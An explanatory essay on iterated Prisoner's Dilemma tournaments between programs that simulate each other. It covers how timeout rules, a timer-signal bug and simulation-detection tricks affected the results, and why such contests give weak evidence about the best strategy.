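In 2014, another LessWrong user organised a tournament in which 11 programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds. The programs could not read each other's code, but they could run the opponent on any history of earlier rounds. Each had five seconds per move. The lower-scoring half dropped out after each stage until one program remained or the survivors tied. The organiser repeated the tournament 1,000 times.

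The programs used different rules when their simulations timed out:

| Program | After a simulation timed out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DavidMonRoBot | Played tit for tat | Tied for first 968 times |
| VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot | Defected | Tied for first 963 times |
| TwoFacedTit | Cooperated | Survived the first stage 999 times but never won |
| SimpleTFTseerBot | Defected | Never survived the first stage |

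CheeseBot also tied for first 968 times, and TatForTit won the other 32 tournaments outright. VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot and SimpleTFTseerBot, written by the same person, both defected after a timeout but had very different results, so the timeout rule alone did not determine a program's success.

A timeout matters less in a repeated game because the player soon sees the opponent's actual move. In this tournament, tit for tat scored 99 against a program that always defected, only 1 point less than it would have scored by defecting throughout. A player who cooperates by mistake in a one-shot game has no later rounds in which to respond.

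DavidMonRoBot used timeouts to detect opponents that ran simulations. It simulated each opponent against a program designed to make simulations run out of time. If the opponent timed out, DavidMonRoBot classified it as a simulator that would probably punish defection, and played tit for tat. DavidMonRoBot also limited its simulations to a few hundred milliseconds so that opponents could simulate it in time.

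### When timers fail

Before the 2014 tournament, a participant testing the sample programs found a fault in how the timers worked. The participant's program, TrollBot, simulated each opponent against a program called MirrorBot for up to 10 milliseconds. It then did the opposite of what the opponent did in the simulation, or cooperated if time ran out.

When TrollBot played a sample program called SmarterMirrorBot, the following happened:

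1. TrollBot set a 10-millisecond timer and simulated SmarterMirrorBot against MirrorBot.
2. The simulated SmarterMirrorBot set its own 10-millisecond timer and ran MirrorBot against itself, which never finishes.
3. TrollBot's timer expired first. This should have stopped the whole simulation.
4. The inner timer's code caught the stop signal and treated it as its own. SmarterMirrorBot therefore concluded that only its inner simulation had timed out, and cooperated.
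5. TrollBot received this answer as if it had arrived in time, and defected.

TrollBot should have cooperated, but it beat SmarterMirrorBot 500 points to 0. Another participant found the fault and suggested a fix, but noted that the result could still depend on which of two nearly simultaneous events happened first.

Timing may also have affected the tournament. Two of the 1,000 runs included an unexpected defection: in one, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot defected against TwoFacedTit in round 43, and in the other, TwoFacedTit defected against VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot in round 50. Each defection led to mutual defection for the rest of the match and changed which programs survived. Participants suspected that unusual processing times were the cause, because TwoFacedTit does not act at random.

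Limits measured in seconds can give different results when the computer is busy. Counting steps would avoid this, but the organiser would still have to ensure that a simulated program cannot catch the signal to stop.

### Disqualifying programs that take too long

A later contest punished slow programs much more severely. In Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, participants wrote short JavaScript programs that could read and run each other. A program that took more than one second to answer lost the entire tournament, and the organiser started again without it.

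This rule gave players a reason to make their opponents time out. In the 2013 tournament, doing so lowered an opponent's score by at most the payoff from one match, but here it removed a competitor. A program that could tell simulations from real matches could do this by looping forever when an opponent simulated it and answering normally in real matches.

The winning program, by a participant called Multicore, protected itself against such tricks. The organiser provided a function for running other programs, but programs could detect when it was running them. Multicore wrote a separate simulator that didn't reveal this. The winning program simulated the opponent's next move and how it would respond to two defections in a row. If the opponent would cooperate at first and then punish both defections, the winning program played tit for tat. Otherwise, it defected.

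Multicore's program scored 85 points, slightly more than the 84 each program would have scored if all had cooperated. Only 42 of the 62 entries were valid. Most of the rest contained errors or broke rules about shared variables. The organiser removed one "for daring to simulate bot 42" but did not explain what went wrong, so this may not have been a successful trap.

### How much the other entries matter

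These contests are good evidence that certain failures occur, such as timers that stop the wrong program, but much weaker evidence about which timeout rule is best. A program's score depends on which other programs people happen to submit.

Suppose a program plays 20 opponents in a one-shot tournament with the payoffs used here. Of the opponents, x always cooperate, y cooperate only with programs that would cooperate with them, and the rest always defect. A program that always defects scores 20 + 3x. A conditional cooperator scores 20 + 2x + 2y, which is higher only if y is more than half of x. With three unconditional cooperators and one conditional cooperator, defecting wins by 29 points to 28. If one of the defectors is replaced by a conditional cooperator, conditional cooperation wins by 30 to 29.

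In the 2013 tournament, four of the 21 programs acted at random and three always cooperated, so simulating programs had little to gain by cooperating with a third of their opponents. Some participants chose simple programs because they didn't know the programming language, and at least one complicated program failed because of an error. The ranking could have been different if the participants had all been experienced programmers.

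Participants can also have incentives outside the game that differ from the payoffs inside it. In the Manifold contest, people could bet on the winner. One participant, who had no arrangement with Multicore, submitted three programs that helped Multicore's program in order to profit from betting on it. According to Multicore's analysis, the top five programs would have finished in the same order without such help.

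Running a tournament many times removes the luck of random moves, but it doesn't make the field more representative. To measure the effect of a timeout rule, an organiser could enter versions of one program that differ only in that rule and test each against many different fields, which none of these three contests did.
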